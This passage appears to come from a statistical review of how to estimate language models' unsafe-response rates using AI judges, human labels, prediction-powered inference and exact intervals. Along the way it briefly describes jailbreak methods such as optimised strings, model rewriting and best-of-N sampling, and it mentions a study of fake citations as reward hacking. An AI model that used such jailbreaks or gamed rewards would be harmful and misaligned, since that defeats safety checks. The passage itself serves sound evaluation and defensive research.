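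When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were equal, the judge-only intervals came close to 90% coverage only near a true rate of 50%, where false positives and false negatives cancel. All the corrected methods stayed near 90% throughout, although error-rate correction often exceeded it when there were few labels. The corrected methods differed far more in width than in coverage. Tuned PPI typically gave intervals 35 to 55% narrower than untuned PPI, and with the weakest judge, error-rate correction gave intervals roughly ten times as wide as tuned PPI did.

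Lee and colleagues used a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels. They ran 10,000 replications at each of 21 true rates, from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. The judge-only interval almost never contained the true rate except at a few rates near 75%, where this judge's errors cancel. The interval with error-rate correction contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates.

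However, those 200 labels consisted of 100 items from each true class. If 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, raters would have to read about 10,000 responses to find 100 unsafe ones, and a random 200 would contain about two. Lee and colleagues also propose an adaptive version, which starts with a pilot of ten labels per class and divides the remaining labels between the classes to shorten the interval, but even ten unsafe responses may be hard to find for a very safe model. Neither simulation includes any rate between zero and 5%, where most well-trained models probably fall.

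Agreement with human raters is a poor guide to whether an analyst can skip the correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when judge and humans agreed "almost perfectly". A judge that agrees closely with humans adds little random noise, so a small systematic preference for one of the two systems being compared can easily reach statistical significance.

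### Chatbot Arena votes

Real judges may make errors that no simulation includes. The most convenient real data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The target is a model's win rate instead of the unsafe rate, and the votes serve as the human labels.

Chen and colleagues chose three pairs of models and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge every comparison. They kept the human votes on a random 10% of comparisons, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. Sensitivity here is the share of votes for Claude Opus 4 that the judge matched, and specificity is the corresponding share of votes against it.

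| Claude Opus 4 against | Votes | True win rate | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 493 | 52.3% | GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 74% |
| | | | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 414 | 49.6% | GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 50% |
| | | | GPT-5.2 | 82% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 494 | 45.1% | GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 44% |
| | | | GPT-5.2 | 64% | 50% |

The judge-only interval covered the true win rate 0% of the time for GPT-4o-mini on the Gemini 2.5 Pro pair and for both judges on the Qwen pair. For GPT-5.2 on the Gemini 2.5 Pro pair, coverage was nearly perfect. Coverage is this extreme because every split reuses 90% of the same judge labels. The judge's rate therefore barely changes between splits, and the interval contains the true win rate in nearly all of them or almost none. Near-perfect coverage means that the judge's errors happened to cancel on those 414 comparisons,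 which is no reason to trust the judge on others.

The error rates in the table are rough. Each comes from a single 10% sample, which leaves about 20 to 25 votes per figure and a standard error of around ten percentage points. If the figures for GPT-5.2 on the Gemini 2.5 Pro pair were exact, the judge rate would be about 59%, nine points above the truth, and the judge-only interval would almost never have covered the true rate. The true error rates for that pair must therefore have been different. Forty votes can give a valid corrected interval even though they are too few to estimate the judge's error rates reliably.

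Tuned PPI had coverage close to 90% for every pair and judge, with intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Untuned PPI covered slightly too often, with intervals 35 to 44 points wide. Error-rate correction covered 100% of the time, but its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they included most of the possible win rates and were not useful.

Even in the best of these results, adding the judge labels doesn't seem to have made the estimates more precise, since the 41 to 49 visible votes alone would give an interval 23 to 26 points wide by the textbook formula. The theory predicts roughly this for weak judges. With GPT-4o-mini's error rates on the Qwen pair, ρ² is about 2%, and the judge's labels on more than 400 comparisons add about as much information as one extra vote.

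Lee and colleagues ran a similar exercise on older models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 100 random splits into 10% labelled and 90% judged. Their 95% intervals for six models' win rates had coverage between 95% and 99%, with average widths from 18 points for Vicuna-13B to 27 for LLaMA-13B. Chen and colleagues also used error-rate correction but obtained far wider intervals. The width depends heavily on how often the judge agrees with the voters, and they probably agreed more often on the older models, which differed more in quality, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. *AutoEval Done Right* (2025) also applied prediction-powered inference to Chatbot Arena comparisons and found tighter intervals than with human labels alone.

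### Human safety labels

Fewer researchers have tried this on safety data. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to an AI-judged safety evaluation in *Noisy but Valid*. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people labelled responses from the language model Alpaca-7B as safe or unsafe, and had several open models judge the same responses. They also used two collections of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, where the target was the error rate of an AI toxicity classifier.

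Feng and colleagues ask whether an evaluator can certify that a model's failure rate is below some threshold. The evaluator certifies the model only if the data would be unlikely under a failure rate at or above the threshold. If the model is too unsafe, the test should certify it at most 5% of the time. They drew the labelled and judged sets at random 1,000 times for each combination of judge and threshold. The tests based on human labels alone, on error-rate correction and on PPI all broadly kept false certifications to 5%, but they differed in how often they certified a model that was safe enough. PPI usually did better than error-rate correction, especially with poor judges, and a hypothetical test that used the judge's exact error rates did better than either.

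Feng and colleagues claim in the abstract to control false certifications in finite samples, but their theorem allows the rate to exceed 5%. The allowed excess shrinks like one over the square root of the number of human-labelled unsafe responses, of human-labelled safe responses, and of judged responses. With five unsafe responses in the labelled sample, it might be large. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare.

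They also derive when a test based on error-rate correction beats one based on human labels alone:

(q₀ + q₁ − 1)² > [α²q₁(1 − q₁)/θ + (1 − α)²q₀(1 − q₀)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

where α is the threshold. For the judge in the running example, with a true rate of 1% and a threshold of 2%, the left side is 0.72 and the right side about 5.0. The evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. At a true rate of 20% and a threshold of 25%, the right side falls to about 0.4 and the judge is worth having.

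*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports hidden-label tests on seven fully labelled collections of toxic and non-toxic conversation. The targets include an overall rate and patterns such as the risk ratio relating a comment's toxicity to its reply's. In each simulated audit, the analyst reveals between 250 and several thousand human labels under a fixed sampling plan. With 250 labels, the proposed method's 95% intervals for the conversational patterns contained the full-data figure 94.8% of the time on average, and 92.4% in the worst case.

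Judges are often better on some topics than others. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) takes advantage of this by dividing the data into groups, sampling human labels within each, and correcting each group separately. The intervals remain valid for any judge, and experiments confirmed that they can be substantially tighter when the groups and the number of human labels in each are well chosen.

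### Random hiding satisfies the key condition

In all these tests of judge correction, the researcher uses a known random procedure to choose which human labels the estimator may see. Chen and colleagues assume that whether a response has a visible human label is independent of both the human label and the judge label. This assumption must hold in their re-analysis, because a random number generator chose the visible labels. The good coverage therefore confirms that the formulas are right and that a given number of labels is large enough. It can't show that the assumption holds in real evaluations, where the people running them choose which responses to label.

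The responses chosen for human labelling are often not a random sample, for sensible reasons. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), raters labelled 400 responses from two models, balanced between those the automated evaluator had classified as jailbroken and those it had not. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a human check of 185 responses that deliberately included extra unsafe outcomes. Both choices give the raters more unsafe responses than a random sample of the same size might.

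Such a sample needs weights, though. If raters in the running example read 200 flagged and 200 passed responses, they should find about 31 unsafe responses among the flagged ones and usually none among the passed ones. Unweighted counts would give the judge a sensitivity of about 99% and a specificity of about 54%, when the true figures are 90% and 95%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this on average, but only if the evaluator has recorded the selection probabilities.

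### When the labelled sample contains no unsafe response

A random sample can be perfectly valid and still contain nothing to measure. Chen and colleagues' smallest samples, with 20 labels at an unsafe rate of 10%, would include no unsafe response about 12% of the time. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, the same thing happens with 500 labels in most samples:

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

In those samples the estimate is zero. The textbook standard error, √(0 × 1/500), is also zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate of 0.1%. Samples with one to four unsafe responses give intervals that contain the true rate. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains it in about 39% of samples.

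Using the judge does not fix the calculation. Suppose it has its usual error rates, flags 25 of the 500 labelled responses, all of them safe, and flags 5.1% of a separate judged set of 10,000. The methods then give the following 95% intervals.

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, normal approximation | 0% to 0% |
| Tuned PPI, normal approximation | 0% to 0% |
| Untuned PPI, normal approximation | −1.9% to 2.1% |
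| Error-rate correction, Lee and colleagues' adjusted interval | 0% to 4.1% |
| Human labels alone, exact interval | 0% to 0.74% |

Tuned PPI collapses because the human labels are all zero. They therefore have no covariance with the judge labels, so the estimated weight is zero and the method returns the plain average. Computing the interval on the log-odds scale, as Chen and colleagues do, would not help, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Error-rate correction has no unsafe responses from which to estimate sensitivity. Lee and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error rate, which sets the sensitivity at 50%. The interval then contains the true rate but is very wide.

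The exact interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities in place of the normal curve. Its upper limit is the unsafe rate at which a sample with so few unsafe responses would have a probability of only 2.5%. With no unsafe responses among n labels, this means solving

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.025

For n = 500, u is 0.74%. If the evaluator only wants an upper limit, the right side becomes 0.05 and the limit is 0.60%, close to the approximation 3/n. The interval has at least 95% coverage at every true rate if the labels are a random sample of independent responses. Feng and colleagues also suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for rare failures.

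Exact intervals are worth using even when the sample contains a few unsafe responses. One unsafe response in 500 gives an interval from 0.005% to 1.1%. Five give an exact interval from 0.3% to 2.3%, while the normal approximation gives 0.1% to 1.9%.

To show with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 human labels, none of them unsafe. A model with a true rate of 0.05% would pass this test only about 22% of the time, so the evaluator would need to plan for many more labels. Adding judge labels in the usual way would save almost no human labels. At a true rate of 0.1%, ρ² for the running judge is about 0.015, so adding its labels to 500 human labels improves precision about as much as adding eight more human labels.

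Using the judge to choose what people read also has a limit here, because it finds failures efficiently but is poor at ruling them out. Ten of the 10,000 responses in a pool are unsafe at this rate, and the judge should flag nine of them. If raters read all 509 or so flagged responses, they will find those nine, which establishes that at least 0.09% of the pool is unsafe. The upper limit depends on the 9,491 responses that the judge passed. If raters also read a random 500 of those and find nothing, up to 0.74% of the passed responses could still be unsafe, and the upper limit for the whole pool is about 0.8%. A simple random sample of 1,009 responses from the pool would typically contain one unsafe response and give an upper limit of about 0.55%.

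*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for scarce labels. It fits the unsafe rate and the judge's error rates jointly, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range computed from the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces variance, and the paper reports a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that don't divide the data into groups. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. A smaller squared error does not guarantee coverage, though, and the restriction can exclude the true sensitivity when the labelled sample contains no unsafe responses. The central 75% range for the sensitivity then comes entirely from the starting assumption and runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, while the judge in the running example has a true sensitivity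 of 90%.

As a simpler precaution, Arawjo's statistical package, evalstats, reports no results when there are fewer than 15 human labels. This minimum is reasonable for fairly common outcomes, but if 0.1% of responses are unsafe, a sample of 15 will include no unsafe response 98.5% of the time. Arawjo also advises that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. By this rule, the judge in the running example is worth using for a model with 50% unsafe responses but too poor to use for a model with 1%. An evaluator should therefore calculate ρ² at the unsafe rate of the model under test rather than take it from an earlier validation study.

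### A hundred answers to each prompt

The exact interval and the earlier formulas assume that responses are independent. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so evaluators can also enlarge a dataset by asking the same question again. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled each prompt repeatedly, had GPT-4o-mini label the answers, and estimated the probability of failure per answer.

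Repeated answers reveal failures that a single answer would miss, but they are not independent evidence about prompts in general. A model that gives an unsafe answer to a prompt once is likelier than average to do so again. Let r be the correlation between the labels of two answers to the same prompt, and k the number of answers per prompt. The equivalent number of independent responses is

total responses / [1 + (k − 1)r]

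With 100 prompts, 100 answers each and r = 0.3, this is 10,000/30.7, or about 326. The next table keeps r at 0.3 and varies the design.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total responses | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,703 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

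With 100 prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.3, or about 333 independent responses, however many answers the evaluator collects. The n in root-n is then the number of prompts.

Suppose human raters label all 10,000 answers from the 100 prompts and find 10% of them unsafe. The textbook interval runs from 9.4% to 10.6%. The correct standard error is about 5.5 times the textbook one, so the textbook interval would cover the true rate in only about 28% of studies.

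A simple fix is to calculate the unsafe share for each prompt and treat the resulting 100 numbers as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √100, and the interval is their average plus or minus 1.98 standard errors, from the t distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. In the example, this gives about 6.7% to 13.3%. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate r, because the spread between prompts already reflects it. Resampling whole prompts with the bootstrap is a common alternative, but Arawjo found bootstrap intervals unreliable in evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

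The wide interval is right if the 100 prompts are a random sample from a larger population and the evaluator wants to describe that population. If the claim is only about those 100 prompts, the standard error reflects only the randomness of the answers, not the differences between prompts, and is about 0.25 percentage points instead of 1.7. A report of either interval should state which claim it supports.

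The differences between human and judge labels are also correlated within prompts, because a judge that misreads a prompt is likely to mislabel many of the answers to it. The evaluator should therefore average these differences by prompt before computing the variance of the rectifier. Spreading the same number of human labels over more prompts also makes the correction more precise. If r is 0.3 for the quantity of interest, labeling five answers to each of 100 prompts gives about as much information as 227 independent labels, while labeling one answer to each of 500 prompts gives as much as 500.

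Treating repeated answers as independent is especially misleading when failures are rare. If raters find no unsafe answer among the 10,000, the exact interval for independent responses has an upper limit of 0.04%, but those answers come from only 100 prompts. A safe method is to count a prompt as a failure if any of its answers is unsafe. None of the 100 prompts failed, so the exact upper limit for the share of prompts that would fail in 100 tries is 3.6%. The unsafe rate per answer can't exceed that share, so 3.6% is a valid upper limit for it too. This limit is pessimistic, but a much lower one requires more prompts or an assumption about how the unsafe probability varies between prompts.

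The share of prompts that fail at least once is sometimes more relevant than the unsafe rate per answer, because an attacker can try again. This share can't be calculated from that rate alone. If 1% of answers are unsafe and answers are independent, 63% of prompts would produce at least one unsafe answer in 100 tries. If the unsafe probability instead varies between prompts according to a beta distribution with mean 1% and r = 0.3, only about 9% would.

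*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three open models and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two of the attacks. It recommends that evaluators define success explicitly, give every attack the same number of responses, and report how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. Each prompt contributes a single yes or no to the resulting cumulative rate, so an exact interval based on the number of prompts is suitable.

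## Audits of safety judges against human raters

The judge in the running example catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Researchers test real judges by comparing their verdicts with human labels on the same responses. The results vary widely for one widely used judge, the HarmBench classifier, a Llama 2 model trained to recognise harmful replies. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that it agreed with human raters on 90% of responses, and Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found 88% agreement on another dataset. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that it was right about only 45% of one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's, where guessing would give 50%.

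All three audits used the same classifier, but the people in them labelled very different selections of responses.

### An audit of flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four open models (Gemma 3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B) on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The requests were sent unchanged and with four jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's refusals. Two of the jailbreaks add an optimised string of characters, and one of them uses a judge's score to guide the optimisation. The third uses a second model to rewrite the request. The fourth, best-of-N, alters characters at random and samples up to 10,000 replies. A judge called StrongREJECT scored every reply, and people labelled only the replies it flagged.

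The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first must be right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 replies and contractors labelled 4,272. The paper also gives the share of harmful replies as 78%, but it lists 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, so the share is 22%. The lower figure also fits the paper's remark that there were fewer replies at each higher level of harm. Nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were therefore false.

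The main comparison tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies. Half the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%. Accuracy varied with the attack and the category of harm, and replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. These effects also interacted. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified requests were among its hardest to judge, but the larger Gemma's were easier. Changing the threshold for flagging a reply didn't help much. On the Llama replies, the judge JailJudge ranked a random harmful reply above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

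These accuracies measure the judges' performance on the balanced set, not on all replies. StrongREJECT flagged everything in the balanced set, so its accuracy there is 50%, however well it did on the replies it passed. Any judge that shares most of its mistakes will also score close to 50%. Suppose another judge has the error rates of the running example, but wrongly flags half of the safe replies that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged, because the two judges tend to err on the same replies. If 1% of all replies are unsafe, this judge classifies about 95% of all replies correctly, but only about 70% of those in the balanced set.

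The finding still matters for jailbreak research, which usually counts flagged replies as successes. Here the other judges could hardly tell real successes from false ones. Best-of-N is affected most, because a single false flag among thousands of replies can count as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 safe replies.

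The researchers also propose a benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges did best, where average accuracy rises to 70%. Some of the improvement is probably luck, since they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. The benchmark also measures a different quantity, the unsafe rate on requests whose answers are easy to judge.

### Multiplying by precision

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao both recommend multiplying the attack success rate (the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful) by the judge's precision. In one of the former's examples, this moves best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. The correction removes the false flags, but it does nothing about the unsafe responses that the judge missed:

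judge rate × precision = share of responses both flagged and unsafe = q₁θ

Even if the evaluator knows the precision exactly, the corrected rate is too low whenever the sensitivity q₁ is below 100%. For the judge in the running example, the corrected rate is 0.9% when the true rate is 1%, which is much closer than the raw 5.85%. The error can be much larger with a less sensitive judge.

Gao used 596 responses from the validation data for the HarmBench classifier, each with the majority verdict of three raters. Gao also tested three small general-purpose models as judges. The published precision, sensitivity and counts imply that the raters called 270 responses (45.3%) unsafe. The last two columns of this table come from the same figures.

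| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Judge's rate | Rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which had the advantage of data built to validate it. The other judges' rates were already too low, and the correction lowers them further, as Gao acknowledges. Those judges are small models using a prompt that Gao didn't tune, so stronger judges may well miss less. Gao also found that adding text around an unsafe response could often reverse a judge's verdict without making the response any safer.

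In the validation sample for the *AI Security Leaderboard*, the automated evaluators showed the same pattern of errors as the weaker judges, wrongly flagging 8 of 354 safe responses and missing 58 of 246 unsafe ones. They flagged 32.7% of the sample, while human raters labeled 41% unsafe. Multiplying the flagged share by precision would lower it to 31.3%, further from the human figure.

The correction can also make an estimate less accurate. In one of Mu's datasets, raters called 73 of 330 responses unsafe, or 22.1%. The reported accuracy and precision of the judge from JailbreakBench, another jailbreak benchmark, imply that it flagged about 85 responses, 55 of them correctly. Its raw rate is 25.8%, and its corrected rate is 16.7%. The judge's false flags had partly offset the unsafe responses it missed, and the correction removed only the false flags.

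An evaluator can't safely use a precision figure from another study either, because precision depends on how common unsafe responses are. The judge in the running example has a precision of 15% when 1% of responses are unsafe and 95% when half are. Different rates of unsafe responses may partly explain why 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were right in one audit, while Mu's results imply about 81% for a different version of the same judge.

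### Labelling responses that the judge passed

The complete formula has a second term for the missed cases:

θ = judge rate × unsafe share of flagged responses + (1 − judge rate) × unsafe share of passed responses

Labels on flagged responses can only estimate the first product. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does not label passed responses, on the grounds that nearly all of them would be refusals and each label would rarely reveal anything. That is reasonable if the aim is to find false flags. But passed responses usually far outnumber flagged ones, so even a small unsafe share among them can make up much of the total.

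*FinSafetyBench* (2026), a test of financial misuse, shows how this can happen with a seemingly excellent judge. For each attack method, people labelled about 50 flagged responses and 50 passed ones. The judge caught 91.5% of the unsafe responses in this sample and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the safe ones, and the paper concludes that it may slightly underestimate attack success. Those figures imply that about 96% of flagged responses and 9% of passed ones were unsafe. If the judge flagged 10% of all responses and the same shares held, the true rate would be

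0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.09 ≈ 18%

and the judge would have caught only about 55% of the unsafe responses. The shares may not hold, since a weak attack will mostly produce plain refusals. To find out, an evaluator has to label a random sample of passed responses.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, audited an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two sets of 900 responses to jailbreaks. The judge sorted the responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Volunteers labelled a random sample from each group, and Bin Safi weighted each label by the inverse of the probability that its response was sampled.

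| Model under test | Compliance by the judge, same sample | Compliance by human raters | 95% interval for the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 27.1% | 22.0% to 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.9% | 28.2% | 18.8% to 40.8% |

The human rate is well above the judge's in both cases, so multiplying the judge's rate by its precision could only have widened the gap. The second interval is wide partly because volunteers read only 18 of the 644 responses the judge had called refusals. Each of those labels represents about 36 responses, and one disagreement with the judge raises the estimated compliance rate by four percentage points. More labels in that group would help most if raters sometimes disagree with the judge there.

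### Why agreement can look better than it is

Some audits are much more favourable to AI judges. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a judge and human raters reached a kappa between 0.81 and 0.84 on safe-or-unsafe verdicts in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected if they kept their overall label rates but assigned labels independently. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.71 for models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers. On its 80 samples, judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

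Mu's best evaluator, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It reached 92% accuracy on 400 responses and 95% on the set of 330, which is harder because it contains no outright refusals. On that second set, it flagged about 77 responses, compared with the raters' 73. Each dataset came from a paper that also proposed one of the evaluators, so that evaluator's definition of success may match the dataset's unusually well. However, JADES ranked first on both datasets, including the one from the paper that proposed a competing method.

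These results are good evidence that a careful judge can agree with human labels on the responses in the test. They are weaker evidence about agreement on a model whose unsafe responses are rare. With the running judge's error rates, kappa is 0.85 when half the responses are unsafe and only 0.25 when 1% are. *Chain of Risk* used a balanced sample, which makes a high kappa easier to reach.

Plain agreement has the opposite fault and can be high for a useless judge, as Dorner and colleagues showed. One of the small judges that Bin Safi tested, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled none of the 900 Gemma responses as compliance, although the reference judge gave 128 of them that label. The two judges still agreed on 78% of the responses, because most were refusals. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge uses each label, which needs no human raters and would expose this failure.

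*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) audited AI-generated citations using a judge that agreed with human labels 96% of the time. That agreement rate could not rule out a judge that called every citation real. In a second, weighted sample with more fabricated citations, the judge's estimated sensitivity was 78%.

### Panels of judges

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this by comparing the judges' agreement on each request with their accuracy. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. A second test measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that all the other judges had misjudged. If errors were independent among harmful replies and among harmless ones, that accuracy should be about the same as usual. For three of the judges, it fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. Both tests used only flagged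 replies, which probably increases the overlap in errors, but they still show that a unanimous panel cannot replace human labels.

Panels of judges are often used to filter responses that a first scorer has flagged. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five judges from different companies re-examined each apparent jailbreak, and at least four had to confirm it. The study had previously used three judges, one of which confirmed 99 to 100% of the cases and so contributed almost nothing. The new panel should remove more false flags, but it doesn't review responses that the first scorer passed, so, like the precision correction, it can only reduce the count. If the first scorer catches 90% of unsafe responses, and each panel member independently confirms 90% of those, the whole procedure finds about 83%.

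### The judge's own idea of safety

A judge may not follow the definition of "unsafe" that an evaluator writes into its instructions. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, mainly on prompts that professional annotators had labelled. The judges were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, presumably because that definition resembled what they had learnt in training.

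The researchers then changed the definition of "safe". In one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. In another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. On 779 prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average but should have changed more than 15%, so at least a tenth of the verdicts still followed the old standard.

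The judges seemed able to understand such instructions. Most of them could apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. They also adapted more than twice as well to the two new definitions when the researchers called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". The difficulty seems to come from what the judges already associate with safety. They adapted more readily to new facts. Brief explanations of recent slang and events raised their average F1, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06 on 194 prompts about things too recent for most of the judges' training data.

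A company with an unusual policy may get an unsafe rate that mostly reflects the judge's training. Prediction-powered inference can correct this only if the human raters apply the company's policy, so their instructions are very important.

### Compliance and harm

Rubrics for human raters differ in what counts as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, raters scored a model's willingness to comply, so malicious code that would never run could count as harmful, and so could a partial answer full of caveats. The *AI Security Leaderboard* counted an answer as harmful only if it gave specific, usable guidance that stayed on the attacker's topic. For technical requests, the answer also had to be detailed enough for an expert to check, although no expert checked it. A vague, hedged answer could therefore be harmful under the first rubric but not the second.

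Neither rubric measures whether a response would help somebody do damage, which depends on whether the instructions work and on what the person could have found elsewhere. A valid interval for the compliance rate is therefore not a valid interval for actual harm, and more labels of the same kind won't change that.

Small rulings on how to label responses can matter as much as the general definition. A model asked how to steal card data may explain how to protect it, which is neither quite a refusal nor compliance. Bin Safi ruled that such answers were evasions and made two further decisions after the judge had labelled the responses. Together, these decisions raised the share of non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7% with the same judge and text, while the compliance rate stayed at about 22%. Evaluators often don't discover that they need a ruling until labelling has begun. *Identically Trained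 Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) added a rule after its first audit to count a response as a refusal if it keeps the form of a request without its content.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until the evaluator defines success. They add that a definition can be precise but still bad, such as "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'". Evaluators also need to check the prompts. One benchmark that Chouldechova and colleagues examined treats a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful, so a helpful answer would count against the model.

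### How far human raters agree

Raters disagree even when they share a rubric, and the amount of disagreement depends on what they read. Two raters reached a kappa of 0.80 on the responses for the *AI Security Leaderboard*. Kappa was only 0.55 in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), where raters judged borderline prompts that researchers had picked from another safety classifier's mistakes.

How researchers combine human ratings also affects how accurate a judge appears. *BabelSafe* (2026) had ten people rate each item. Individual ratings of responses matched the AI-generated label 72.6% of the time. When the same ratings were combined by majority vote, the verdict matched the same label for 82.7% of responses, with ties counted as failures to match.

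Some human labels are mistakes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three AI models were unanimous more often than three people given the same definitions. Some of the people had put conversations in a neighbouring category instead of applying the definition they were given. The models' greater unanimity is a reason to check the human labels too, although the models could still be wrong, since judges often share errors.

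Researchers who recheck human labels have to include labels that agree with the automated verdict as well as those that differ. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, reviewers reread only the 84 responses on which the first human label differed from the automated verdict, without seeing either. They changed 18 labels, and agreement rose from 86% to 89%. Agreement could not have fallen, because all 84 labels started out as disagreements and any change made them match the automated verdict. Reviewers did not reread the other 516 responses, where the human label and the automated verdict agreed but may both have been wrong. Rereading a random sample of those as well would have made the check fairer.

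Random rater errors do not average out when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the share of responses a careful panel would judge unsafe, which is 1%, but hires single raters who miss 5% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. These raters will label about 2.9% of responses unsafe, and prediction-powered inference will converge on that figure because it treats their labels as the truth.

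### An interval under a contested standard

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) shows how much two competent raters can differ. Two people and an AI judge labelled the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs. The people agreed on 92.6% of them, but the first called 161 responses harmful and the second 103. The judge called 163 harmful, so its count seems almost unbiased when compared with the first rater's and nearly 60% too high when compared with the second's.

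If we treat the pairs as a random sample, the standard 95% interval is 13.2% to 17.5% with the first rater's labels and 8.0% to 11.6% with the second's, so the intervals don't overlap. The published figures imply 78 disagreements between the raters, and in 68 of them only the first rater saw harm. This looks like a difference in strictness. Labelling more responses would measure that difference more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

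Defining θ as the share of responses that human raters would label unsafe requires a rule for combining their labels when they disagree. Suppose 5% of responses would each be labeled unsafe by 30% of raters, and the rest by none. The unsafe rate is then 1.5% when averaged over raters, but zero by majority vote of a large panel. Either can be a sensible target, but an interval for one may exclude the other.

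If the target is the average rater, the number of raters is also a sample size. With only the two raters above, a t interval for the average rate among all such raters would be plus or minus 35 percentage points, however many responses they read. Spreading 500 responses over 50 raters is better than giving them all to two. The evaluator can then calculate the standard error from the differences between raters, as with repeated answers to a prompt.

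Some responses may have no agreed label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses and discussed their disagreements, but still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. The sample was chosen to include many responses on which AI judges had disagreed, so this share would normally be lower. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear cases.

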